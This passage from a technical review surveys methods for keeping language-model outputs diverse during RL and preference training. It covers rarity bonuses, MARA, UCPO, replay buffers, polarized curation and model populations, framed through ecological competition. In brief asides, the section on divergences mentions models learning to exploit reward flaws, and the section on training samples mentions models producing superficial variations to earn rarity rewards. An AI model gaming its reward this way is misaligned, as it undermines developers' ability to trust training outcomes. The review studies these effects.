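| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 of the seven methods compared, though its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower for the smallest model. Its lead over the best alternative was under one percentage point for every model. The largest gains over GRPO were on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. Because pass@64 does not measure how correct answers are divided among modes, the team also measured the fraction of equations in each correct solution that did not appear in the others. This fraction rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO.

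### Adding the negative logarithm of the share

Preference matching is designed for human preferences rather than automatic checks. Xiao and colleagues wanted a policy that reproduces the reward model's preferences, so that a 60–40 split among raters leads to a 60–40 split among responses. They asked what function R(π), added to the reward, would make this policy the best one.

At the optimum, a small shift of probability between responses cannot help, so r + R(π) + π · R′(π) must have the same value for every response. In the policy they want, each response's probability is proportional to exp(r), which means that r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation for R, and its solution is −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The score of a mode is then

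f_i = r_i − ln p_i.

Every mode passes the invasion test under preference matching, as it does under the usual KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for responses that the reference policy favours. Preference matching keeps the entropy bonus, fixes its strength at 1 and drops the reward tied to the reference policy. The 51–49 preference therefore produces a 51–49 policy regardless of the starting policy.

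Dropping the reference policy caused problems because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and each receives a little probability. After training with the plain version, text from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The researchers found that the output did not read like human writing, so they applied the −ln π term only to responses whose reference probability was above a threshold and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest.

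To evaluate this conditional version, the researchers measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses differed from the preferences of a reward model trained on human choices. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This shows a closer match to the reward model but not necessarily more variety. In the same comparison for Llama-2-7B, responses more than doubled in length, and the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

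Matching raters is also the wrong goal for some prompts. If 10% of raters choose a false answer to a factual question, a policy that matches them perfectly gives that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend matching only where no single answer is correct.

### Raising the reward of neglected answers

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the observation that a KL-penalized policy preserves the reference odds between equally rewarded answers. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that these odds become even. It picks a threshold for a good response and, in each batch, finds the good response z with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then gets the reward

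r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)],

while responses below the threshold keep their original reward. Suppose two correct answers have reference shares of 80% and 20%, and β is 0.1. The more common one keeps its reward of 1, and the other gets 1 + 0.1 · ln 4, or about 1.14. Under the KL penalty, this extra reward multiplies the rarer answer's odds by four, so both answers end up equally likely.

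In ecological terms, the bonus is mainly an equalizing mechanism. It depends on an answer's reference share, which is fixed, and doesn't grow if the answer becomes rarer during training. Without a KL penalty, the answer with a reward of 1.14 would simply exclude the other. The penalty supplies the stabilization, and adding it to the new reward gives every good mode the score

f_i = constant − β ln p_i.

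The reference share cancels out, so a good mode can recover even if the reference policy rarely produced it. But the stabilization is only as strong as β, so the balance is easily upset. If GRPO divides the rewards by a standard deviation of 0.5 and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, the bonus in the example doubles. The shares then settle at 80% for the originally rare answer and 20% for the other.

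GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language-model tasks with and without automatic checks, and on a model that designs molecules. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality, and say that the method works with either direction of the KL penalty. For tasks without a checker, they set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards. An answer that only a minority of people prefer can fall below this threshold because its reward is lower, and MARA then does not help preserve it.

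### How quickly a rare answer recovers

The next table compares the strength of these signals when two correct answers have equal rewards and together hold all the probability, and the reference policy has the same uneven split as the current policy. Each figure is the rate, in log odds, at which the rare answer gains on the common one. The calculations use exact gradients, with β = 0.1 for MARA and the KL penalty and τ = 0.2 for UCPO.

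| Training signal | Natural-gradient steps, rare answer at 1% | Ordinary steps, rare answer at 1% | Ordinary steps, rare answer at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, or reward with a KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MARA with a KL penalty | 0.46 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| Preference matching | 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| UCPO objective | 9.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

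The sizes depend on the settings, but how they change as a mode's share falls from 1% to 0.01% does not. Ordinary steps multiply each mode's push by its share. A logarithmic bonus grows too slowly to make up for this, so under preference matching or MARA the recovery almost stops when a mode becomes very rare. A bonus proportional to 1/p, where p is the mode's share, cancels the multiplication exactly. Lochab and colleagues chose their divergence for this reason. They point out that the opposite divergence, KL(q ‖ u), amounts to an entropy bonus, and that common responses dominate its gradient.

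A strong bonus can also preserve bad answers. The following table gives the final shares for the earlier rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, assuming equal reference shares. A response counts as good or correct if its reward is at least 0.8, and MARA uses the best answer as its anchor. The last column shows the combined share of the bad answers if there are a hundred of them, each with a reward of 0.1.

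| Training signal | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.1 | A hundred bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| UCPO | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 45% | 5% | 84% |
| Preference matching | 43% | 39% | 18% | 96% |

Open-ended prompts have far more bad answers than good ones, so under inverse probability scaling, even a small reward for each bad answer can give bad answers a large combined share. Rewards learned from human comparisons are also a problem, because the comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding 1 to all three rewards leaves every gap unchanged but moves the shares from 50%, 45% and 5% to 40%, 38% and 22%. A negative reward has no corresponding share. The method therefore suits right-or-wrong checks much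 better than ordinary preference rewards. UCPO and MARA avoid the problem by identifying acceptable answers before favouring the rare ones, but they need a checker or threshold that does this reliably.

### Entropy bonuses and other divergences

The simplest way to reward variety is to add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a strength ε, to the usual objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy then makes each wrong answer exp(−1/ε) times as likely as each correct one. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus removes wrong answers entirely, but this formula always leaves them some probability. In a setting like their simulation, with 3 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, wrong answers would get 4% of the probability at ε = 0.2 and 43% at ε = 0.5. In their runs, stronger bonuses also moved more probability to wrong answers.

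An entropy bonus can also harm training on easy problems. When all the responses in a group are correct, GRPO's reward signal disappears and only the bonus changes the policy, so it spreads probability to wrong answers. Lochab and colleagues tried four bonus strengths with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 percentage points over GRPO, and the weakest lowered pass@64 on AIME from 63% to 53%. Entropy bonuses also reduced the diversity of equations among correct solutions, from 0.182 to 0.154. A more targeted method, which adds entropy to the advantages instead of the objective, did much better on pass@64 and came within 0.2 points of UCPO on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

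Another option is to change how the penalty measures distance from the reference policy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that RLVR research has largely overlooked this option, which might counter both the fall in pass@K and the loss of skills the model had before training. The forward KL penalty, for example, gives a mode the score r_i + β u_i / p_i. Its bonus has the same 1/p form as inverse probability scaling, so it still works on very rare modes under ordinary steps, but it pulls the policy toward the reference shares rather than equal ones.

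Xiao and colleagues add that the usual KL penalty is better for matching raters' preferences than other f-divergences, the family that includes both directions of KL. Even with β = 1 and equal reference shares, only the usual KL penalty reproduces the reward model's preferences.

*SAGE* (2026), a study of exploration in RLVR, reviews methods that remove the KL penalty, replace it with another divergence or change its strength during training. These methods can improve pass@K, but weakening the constraint that keeps the model near the reference policy often makes training unstable. The model may then learn to exploit flaws in the reward, or its single-attempt accuracy may fall.

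### Rewarding a set of responses

A reward can also depend on the whole group of responses. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models to pick one item from a list of L equally valid options. An item that makes up a fraction p of the valid responses in its group earns

1 − (p − 1/L),

and an invalid response earns −1. If all responses are valid, natural-gradient steps change the log odds between two items at the rate p_j − p_i. This is the exact opposite of the agreement reward that Hwang and Hwang analysed, so it drives the policy toward equal shares instead of a single answer.

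Unlike the bonuses above, this one is limited, with a very rare item scoring at most 1 point more than one that fills the whole group. Adding a quality reward with larger differences could therefore still exclude the rare item, as a large fitness difference does in the Lotka-Volterra model. The limit also means that even the most common valid item earns more than an invalid one, so rarity never makes an invalid response worthwhile.

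The training lists had 4 to 12 items, and the researchers tested the models on lists from other categories. The 32-billion-parameter model's average distance from an even choice, where 0 means perfectly even, fell from 0.43 to 0.06. Training also increased variety on questions without a list. When asked 500 times to name something such as a city or a celebrity, the original model gave an average of 24 different answers across ten categories, and the trained model gave 147.

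Creative writing also became more varied, although the training had included none. Across eight tasks, such as writing a haiku or inventing a fruit, the average embedding distance between outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Anschel and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These results suggest that a model can learn from very simple examples to vary its answers in general, but they do not show that it will preserve a particular answer favoured by a minority, because the reward never refers to one.

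### What the training sample can miss

All of these methods have to observe a rare response before they can reward it. Inverse probability scaling gives a mode the same average push at any share, but only if it uses the mode's true share. In a group of eight, a mode that appears once has an estimated share of 12.5%, however rare it really is. If its true share is 0.1%, it appears in about 0.8% of groups, and the estimate is then 125 times the true share. Its average push is therefore less than 1% of what the true share would give. A mode that the policy never samples gets no push, which is why some methods replay stored solutions instead of relying on the policy to produce them.

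Small groups also make the estimates noisy. If two answers have equal shares, a group of eight splits four to four only 27% of the time. In the other groups, the method favours whichever answer appeared less often. Larger groups give better estimates but allow more extreme rewards, since an answer that appears once in a group of 64 has its reward multiplied by 64. The researchers limit this multiplier by raising any estimated share below a set floor to that floor.

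On the causal-graph task, groups of four recovered 17.6% of the valid answers. Groups of eight recovered 27.5% with a low floor and 42.0% with a floor of 0.2. Groups of 16 with the same 0.2 floor did best, at 43.9%, but groups of 32 recovered only 25.6% and groups of 64 recovered 42.2%. The researchers recommend moderately sized groups and a mild floor, although results this irregular only weakly support any precise setting.

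The definition of a mode matters even more when rare responses earn a reward. Suppose a program counts eight wordings of "Cairo" as eight different answers and recognizes only one wording of "Nairobi". Inverse probability scaling would converge to a distribution that gives Cairo eight ninths of the probability, which the program would measure as perfectly even. A model could also learn to produce superficial variations because they are easier to find than new ideas. Fitness sharing has the same weakness, since its results depend on the distance at which two candidates stop counting as similar.

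UCPO and MARA can work without explicitly defined modes because they use the probability of each whole response, but this probability depends heavily on length. If one correct response is 200 tokens longer than another, and each extra token has a probability of 90%, the longer response is about 1.4 billion times less likely. Under UCPO's formula, it would receive almost all of the weight reserved for rare responses, even if both responses used the same method. Under MARA with β = 0.01, it would receive an extra reward of 0.21. Equalizing the probabilities of individual responses also leaves modes unequal, because an approach that can be worded in many ways still gets more total probability.

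Rewarding rare modes preserves only the differences used to define those modes, even when a program identifies the modes correctly. In the grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, the policy kept visiting both under inverse probability scaling, whereas under GRPO it had converged on one. But the reward did not distinguish between paths to the same destination, and the policy still collapsed onto a few of them.

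## Separate niches for prompts, users and models

A rarity bonus works only if training can recognize and reward the rare mode, whereas resource partitioning, as when birds eat different seeds, needs no such recognition. The equivalent in training would be a second limiting factor, so that a mode that becomes common uses up its own opportunities faster than its rivals'. Some of the papers discussed below borrow the idea of competitive exclusion, but none applies the limiting-factor rule to preference optimization, so the ecological interpretations of their methods are inferences.

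### One winner per prompt

Without a KL penalty, the modes for a single prompt compete through one limiting factor, the policy's average reward on that prompt. A scalar reward therefore supports only one mode per prompt, unless several tie for the highest reward.

Each prompt has its own average reward, and the probability shares of its responses add up to one separately, so prompts act like different habitats. Suppose a concise style earns more reward on half of all prompts and a detailed style earns more on the other half. Each style takes all the probability on the prompts where it earns more. The effective number of modes is then two across all responses but one on any single prompt. A diversity measurement that pools prompts would show no loss, even though a user who asked the same question ten times would get the same style every time.

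This kind of coexistence requires the policy to tell the prompts apart. If the model had to produce each style in the same proportion on every prompt, the style with the higher average reward would take over on all of them. Real models lie between these extremes because all prompts share the same parameters. In Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice experiment, for example, the model settled on the same letter for most questions, as if they formed a single habitat.

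*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares the two levels of diversity in supervised fine-tuning on solutions that reason either in code or in ordinary language. When the mode of reasoning varied only between problems, the model increasingly concentrated on a few modes. When it also varied within each problem, the model largely kept its range. Variety between problems is therefore not enough to preserve several approaches to the same prompt.

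### Telling the model whom it is answering

Developers can divide one prompt into several habitats by adding information to it, such as a label for the user's group. But the label has to be reliable. Suppose it is correct for a fraction a of the people in each group, and the minority makes up a fraction q of everyone. Among people with the minority's label, true members outnumber the others only if

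q · a > (1 − q)(1 − a), which simplifies to a > 1 − q.

A 40% minority therefore needs labels more than 60% accurate, and a 5% minority needs labels more than 95% accurate. With less accurate labels, the majority's answer wins under both labels. Demographic labels may often be too inaccurate, since Ali and colleagues found low agreement about toxicity within demographic groups.

The protection also depends on the prompt including a group label when someone uses the model. If some training prompts have no label, they form another habitat, where everyone's choices are pooled and the majority's answer wins. Users who don't state their group then get that answer. If every training prompt has a label, the model's response to an unlabelled prompt depends on how it generalizes.

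*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning strategies. Developers train either a separate specialist model for each strategy or one model that sees a different prefix for each. Using one model has the advantage that the strategies can share knowledge. The samples are then divided evenly among the specialists or prefixes. Because the sampler sets this division, a strategy keeps its share of the samples even if it rarely succeeds. The basic method requires developers to know the strategies in advance and label the training data by strategy.

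### Annotation-anchored training

Springer and colleagues developed a method in which the model generates its own condition, a short list of tags, before writing a response. For pretraining, they split documents into chunks and use a language model to tag each chunk with details such as its topic, location and characters. The tags are placed before the chunk. Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss excludes the tags. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to write a response that fits given tags, without directly teaching it to prefer the tags in the fine-tuning data.

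When someone uses the finished model, it generates tags first and then a response. Before one story, it produced tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and Mir Hussein duly appeared in the text. With z for the tags, the probability of a response is

P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z).

R, the distribution of tags, comes from pretraining, while Q, the way of responding to them, comes from fine-tuning.

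The next table shows the method's story diversity alongside the entropy figures given earlier for the team's models. In the last column, the annotation-anchored model responds without generating tags.

| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Annotation-anchored, no tags at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
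| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

The method avoided 85% of the usual loss in the largest model, 73% in the smallest and 56% in the middle one. Average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed within 1.4 percentage points of standard fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on stories with a narrow range of personas hardly changed the annotation-anchored model's range.

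When the models ran without tags, almost all of the benefit disappeared, and the two smaller models were less diverse than their counterparts with standard fine-tuning. Using tags only in fine-tuning also left diversity close to the standard level. Developers therefore have to annotate the pretraining data and can't just add this protection to a finished model.

In ecological terms, each set of tags is a habitat of fixed size. If tags for desert stories have a 5% probability, the best desert story can take over that 5% but no more. This limit comes from leaving the tags out of the loss, not from competition, so if something made a tag rarer, nothing would restore its probability.

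The results come from supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the habitats would survive preference optimization or RLVR. If a reward for the response also changed the probabilities of the tags, the tags would compete under the replicator equation, and those with the highest average reward would displace the others. Excluding the tags from the update, as before, would remove this direct pressure, although changes to shared parameters could still affect them.

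### When several rewards support several modes

Using several rewards does not by itself create more niches. If developers add a helpfulness score to a safety score, the sum is a single reward and supports a single winner. The same is true if they add up one reward for each group of users, whatever fixed weights they choose.

More modes can survive if the weights depend on the policy. Let r_g(i) be the reward that group or objective g gives mode i, and let u_g be the policy's average reward from g. If training maximizes some function F of these averages, natural-gradient steps give

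d ln p_i / dt = Σ_g w_g (r_g(i) − u_g), with w_g = ∂F/∂u_g.

When F is a plain sum, every weight w_g is constant. If w_g instead increases as u_g falls, a group gains influence when the policy serves it badly. Each group can then act as a limiting factor, and M groups can support up to M modes, apart from ties.

A max-min objective takes this to the extreme, since it scores a policy by the average reward of the group it serves worst. Suppose one group gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and a second group does the opposite. Each group's average reward is then the share of its preferred answer, so the best policy splits evenly between A and B. If A rises to 70%, the second group becomes the worst served, and the objective rewards only an increase in B. This is negative frequency dependence, and it occurs even if the second group contains only 1% of users.

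Max-min training protects groups rather than particular answers. If both groups give a compromise C a reward of 0.6, a policy that always gives C scores 0.6, while an even mixture of their favourites, A and B, scores 0.5. C therefore replaces both. The objective also has to compare rewards across groups, but pairwise choices determine only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding 0.5 to all the second group's rewards leaves those differences unchanged but moves the best mixture of A and B from 50–50 to 75–25.

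Unlike a model that needs a group label, a model trained this way needs no information about the user, but its answers don't depend on the user's group. Under the even mixture, members of both groups get their favourite only half the time.

### Curating data with two opposed rewards

In 2025, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, in *Embrace the Diversity*, proposed a way to retrain a model repeatedly on its own outputs without losing its variety. They called it polarized curation, and they give the full analysis in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026). In each round, the model generates pools of candidates. For each pool, the procedure uses reward 1 with probability q and reward 2 otherwise, and it selects a candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r(i)) under the chosen reward. The model then trains on the selected candidates. With large pools and perfect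 retraining, the new shares are

p_i′ = p_i · [ q · exp(r_1(i)) / Z_1 + (1 − q) · exp(r_2(i)) / Z_2 ],

where Z_1 and Z_2 are the policy's averages of exp(r_1) and exp(r_2).

These averages act as two limiting factors. As the mode that reward 1 favours becomes common, Z_1 rises and the mode gains less from each further selection. Reward 2 still selects its full quota, a fraction 1 − q of the training examples. Averaging the two rewards into one score would remove these quotas, and only one mode would remain.

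Falahati and colleagues prove that both modes survive if each reward's quota is large enough compared with the "leakage", which is how well the other mode scores on that reward. As the leakage falls to zero, the modes' shares approach q and 1 − q.

The case of exactly two modes has a simple solution. Suppose each reward favours its own mode by a gap of Δ. Setting p_i′ equal to p_i gives the mode favoured by reward 1 a final share of

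(q(e^Δ + 1) − 1) / (e^Δ − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The mode can recover from rarity only if q > 1/(1 + e^Δ). The table shows its final share when reward 1 is the one that a minority favours.

| How often the minority's reward selects (q) | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 37% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

A larger reward gap makes exclusion more severe under a single pooled reward, but with separate rewards it protects the minority's mode, because the two rewards then favour fewer of the same outputs. A smaller minority needs a larger gap to protect its mode.

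A compromise answer can still displace both modes. If the rewards have equal quotas and very large gaps, an answer that scores less than ln 2 (about 0.69) below the best on each reward excludes both favourites. The researchers saw modes merge in a simulation where each reward fell with the squared distance from its own target point. The policy kept two clusters when the targets were far apart but merged them when the targets were less than about 2 apart. At a distance of 2, the midpoint scores 1 below the best on each reward, which is fairly close to the calculated limit of 0.69.

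Falahati and colleagues describe the division of probability as a fair bargain because, as leakage vanishes, it maximizes a product of the two sides' gains, weighted by q and 1 − q (the weighted Nash bargaining solution). The sizes of the gains cancel out, so the division depends only on how often each reward selects examples. It is the same whether one side cares ten times as much as the other or both care equally.

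An experiment on images shows that the protection can fail in practice. Researchers retrained an image generator for 25 rounds with rewards for two classes of object. With equal quotas, the effective number of classes, calculated from the reported entropy, was 3.0, so the outputs included images outside the two target classes. It was 2.2 with a 40–60 split but only 1.04 with a 30–70 split, almost the same as with a single reward. Under the two-mode formula, such a loss can occur only if the reward gap is below 0.85, so either the effective gap was small or imperfect sampling and retraining weakened the protection.

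The test closest to preference optimization fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B over 30 rounds on responses selected for helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, or safety, as scored by a classifier. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. When equal numbers of responses were selected by each score, the model did reasonably well on both, and about 60% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 47–49% under either score alone. Distinct word pairs measure variety in wording, so this result does not show that two modes of answer survived. Helpfulness and safety are also less opposed than the theory assumes, since one response can be both helpful and safe.

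Using several rewards preserves variety only in the qualities those rewards measure. In another image experiment, one of the three available reward models scored aesthetic quality. When the researchers used only the other two, the outputs' aesthetic scores varied about as little as they did with a single reward.

### Populations that divide up a task

A developer can also maintain several policies and let each specialize. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach before it became a topic in language model training. Its agent has several heads, which are alternative policies that share most of one neural network. In each episode, one head controls the agent and learns from the rewards. The other heads learn from the same episode as if every reward had been zero, so they learn to assign lower value to places that another head already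 visits.

In one test, an agent moved through a maze with green, blue and red mushrooms, worth 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25 per time step. Nine heads trained without the extra update all settled on blue, which was easy to reach. With the update, two heads settled on green, two on blue and five on red, which was farther away.

Each head limits the others more than itself, like an animal defending a territory, whereas stable coexistence requires the opposite. But if we treat the strategies as species and the heads as their members, a popular strategy does limit its own spread by discouraging more heads from adopting it. This effect can fade, as it did in a simple simulated chemistry task where all nine heads eventually learned the most rewarding strategy. Sunehag and colleagues explain that once a head's network can recognize which head is acting, the network can predict a high reward for its own head's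 visits and zero for those of other heads. They do not consider this a fault, because they wanted to find the best strategy rather than preserve all of them.

Li (2026) claims in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. The NichePopulation algorithm maintains eight learners that forecast, for example, weather, traffic or cryptocurrency prices. Conditions switch among four to six regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. Each learner chooses a forecasting method, and only the one with the best result updates its beliefs about which method works in that regime. That learner also raises its "affinity" for the regime, which in effect records where it has won.

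A specialization index measures how concentrated a learner's affinities are, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single regime. It averaged 0.75 when learners received a bonus in their preferred regime, 0.33 without the bonus and 0.13 for random choices. Li takes the 0.33 as proof that competition causes specialization, reasoning that learners in a crowded regime have to share its wins, so they do better elsewhere.

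The algorithm doesn't fully support that reasoning. Without the bonus, a learner's affinity affects neither its choice of method nor its chance of winning. Success in rainy weather doesn't make a learner worse at forecasting clear weather, so one learner could dominate both. An early win improves a learner's later choices in the same regime, which is a priority effect. The index also describes each learner separately, so eight learners that all preferred the same regime would score 1. Together, the specialists used 87% of the available methods, which is better evidence for a division of labour. They also outperformed populations that used a single method by 26.5% on average, but Li did not compare them with a lone learner that switched to the best method for each regime.

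Li defined the regimes in NichePopulation, which serve as separate resources. With only one regime, the learners have nothing to divide. The algorithm keeps all eight learners no matter how rarely they win, so it cannot show whether competition would preserve them. Neither this work nor Diversity Through Exclusion involves a language model.

### Populations of language models

In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved a population of 32 adapters, small sets of weights that modify the same 7-billion-parameter language model. They scored each adapter for helpfulness with a learned reward model, for harmlessness with a safety classifier and for honesty with questions that have known answers. Over 50 generations, they selected adapters, changed their weights at random and sometimes combined them.

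Two mechanisms preserve variety. Selection first favours adapters that no other adapter beats across the three scores. Among adapters of equal rank, it favours those whose scores are most unlike the others', a rule called crowding distance. An adapter so benefits from being unusual, which is negative frequency dependence. The researchers also divide the range of possible scores into a grid of 1,000 cells and keep the best adapter found in each. An adapter in one cell can't displace an adapter in another, so each cell is a protected niche.

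| Method | Coverage of 50 groups of prompts |
|---|---|
| ORPO, a relative of DPO | 70.0% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% |
| EvoPref without the grid | 71.2% |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% |

Coverage is the percentage of prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. Removing either mechanism eliminated nearly all of EvoPref's advantage, so the reserves were not enough without selection for unusual adapters. The advantage is hard to interpret because EvoPref's grid contained 187 adapters on average, while each ORPO run produced one model. Comparing EvoPref with a collection of separately trained ORPO models would show how much of the gain comes from having more models.

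The niches in EvoPref are combinations of scores, not kinds of answer. A religious and a secular response to grief might be equally helpful, harmless and honest. Adapters that specialize in them would compete for one cell, and the grid would keep only one. Someone also has to choose an adapter for each user. If a company gives everyone the same one, its users see only that adapter's range of answers. An earlier method, rewarded soups, trains a separate model for each reward and averages their weights, so someone similarly has to choose the proportions.

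Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked how many models are best when models train on one another's outputs. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the models generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round of training. They judged each population by how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text, averaged over all rounds so far.

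For the smallest model, one copy did best for up to three rounds, but four copies did best over ten. With a model almost three times as large, 16 copies did best over ten rounds. Hodel and West suggest that models learn more from one another's text than from their own, and that once the generated text becomes poor, a model benefits from training on less of it. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text narrowed the differences but hardly changed the best number of models.

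These experiments involved no preference training, and they measured prediction quality rather than the number of surviving modes. Each model received an equal share of the data in every round, so a better model could not displace a poor one.

### Fixed niches and coexistence that training maintains

Making a mode rare and then continuing training would show whether training itself maintains coexistence. The table gives the expected result for each method, inferred from how that method works.

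| Method | Separate resource | What happens to a mode that becomes rare | What happens without the condition at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated user group | Prompts from each group | It recovers on its own group's prompts | The majority's answer, or an unpredictable one |
| Annotation-anchored training | Probability of each set of tags | It stays rare if its tags have become rare | Diversity falls to about the level of standard fine-tuning |
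| Max-min objective | Influence of the worst-served group | It recovers unless a compromise serves every group better | No condition needed |
| Polarized curation | Quota of examples for each reward | It recovers if its quota is large enough | No condition needed |
| EvoPref | Cells of the grid and uncrowded combinations of scores | The grid keeps its adapter, and selection favours unusual ones | Users get the range of a single adapter |

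When a mode recovers, competition drives the recovery, but the developer still defines the groups, rewards or scores that make it possible. Polarized curation also needs someone to hold q steady. Suppose developers set q to the minority's share of recent ratings, and poorly served users leave, as in Saig and Rosenfeld's model. With Δ = 1, the mode favoured by a 40% minority starts with a stable 28% share of outputs. If the minority's share of ratings falls below 27%, that mode can no longer recover once it becomes rare, even though the training rule has not changed.

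## Replay, changing rewards and cyclic preferences

A rarity bonus stops working once the policy no longer produces the rare answer, and a developer has to define any separate niches. Training could instead store answers that the policy has stopped giving, change what it rewards over time, or compare answers so that none wins overall. The ecological counterparts are dormant seeds, variable weather and rock-paper-scissors competition. The evidence on stored answers comes from RLVR, while the work on cyclic preferences concerns human preferences and is mostly theoretical. The links to ecology and the calculations without a named source are inferences.

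### Rehearsing stored solutions

Re:Max, the remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose for mode collapse, keeps a buffer of correct solutions for each training prompt. The buffer saves only the first correct response that the checking program identifies in each mode. It holds up to 16 modes and never discards one.

Each update combines two losses. One comes from 16 fresh responses, scored by the RLVR method MaxRL. The other comes from the buffer B of one prompt x, with a stored example e_c for each mode c:

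L_replay = −(1/|B|) Σ_c log π(e_c|x) / |e_c|.

Here |B| is the number of stored modes and |e_c| is the length of an example in tokens. Reducing this loss makes the stored examples more likely, and each mode has the same weight regardless of how often the policy has found it. Each update uses one buffer, in rotation. Adding the same loss to Dr.GRPO gives a related method, Re:Dr.

The researchers prove that a stored mode cannot vanish in an idealized model, where each mode has its own score and the buffer holds a fixed set of k modes. Replay with strength λ changes the score of a stored mode with share p at the rate

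λ(1/k − p).

Ordinary RLVR barely changes the score of a mode that the policy rarely samples, but replay still raises that score at a rate of nearly λ/k. The proof uses a quantity that training can only lower, which is λ times the replay loss minus a term that increases with accuracy. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the replay loss cannot exceed a fixed limit. That loss is the average of −ln p over the stored modes, where p is a mode's share. It would become infinite if any share reached zero, so every stored mode keeps at least some minimum share above zero.

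The guaranteed floor can be far too low to matter. With Re:Dr's settings and two stored modes that start at 10% each, it is about 10⁻¹⁴¹. But under the same equations, wrong answers eventually disappear and the stored modes end with equal shares, while correct modes outside the buffer slowly decline.

### Results across models and methods

The table shows how much replay added to pass@8, in percentage points, and to pairwise diversity among correct answers, averaged over ModeBench domains.

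| Model | Pass@8, Re:Max against MaxRL | Diversity, Re:Max against MaxRL | Pass@8, Re:Dr against Dr.GRPO | Diversity, Re:Dr against Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +30.7 | +0.30 | +33.7 | +0.29 |
| Falcon3-1B | +13.3 | +0.05 | +44.2 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15.4 | +0.09 | +27.9 | +0.13 |

Accuracy probably rose because replay continues to train the model when the reward gives no signal. In the Python domain, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups under Dr.GRPO contained both right and wrong responses, and the other groups gave no reward signal.

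These tests used new problems, and the buffers held solutions only to training problems. The model must therefore have learned something that transfers to new problems, and the proof about stored modes does not cover such transfer.

Single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. In equation solving, MaxRL ended with no correct answers, while Re:Max reached a pass@8 of 74%. In meal planning, the two had nearly equal accuracy, and Re:Max left slightly less diversity (0.35 against 0.38).

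D'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with eight other RLVR methods on the smallest model. Re:Max raised average diversity by 0.32 over Dr.GRPO and nearly doubled pass@8. The group reward of Anschel and colleagues raised diversity by 0.23. SetPO, which rewards each response for how much variety it adds to its group, raised it by 0.07. The group reward did better than replay on meal planning. D'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for ModeBench, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

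Storing only one solution per prompt produced more than half of the diversity gain. Average diversity was 0.004 under Dr.GRPO, 0.218 when each buffer kept only the first solution found, and 0.372 under full Re:Dr. A single stored solution cannot balance the modes of its prompt, but the stored solutions differ between prompts, so replaying them may stop one solution pattern from spreading to every problem.

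A KL penalty preserves a different set of modes, because it depends on what the reference policy already produces. In meal planning, where the initial model was very diverse, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93, compared with 0.56 for Re:Dr at similar accuracy. In equation solving, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for Re:Dr.

### Replay as a seed bank

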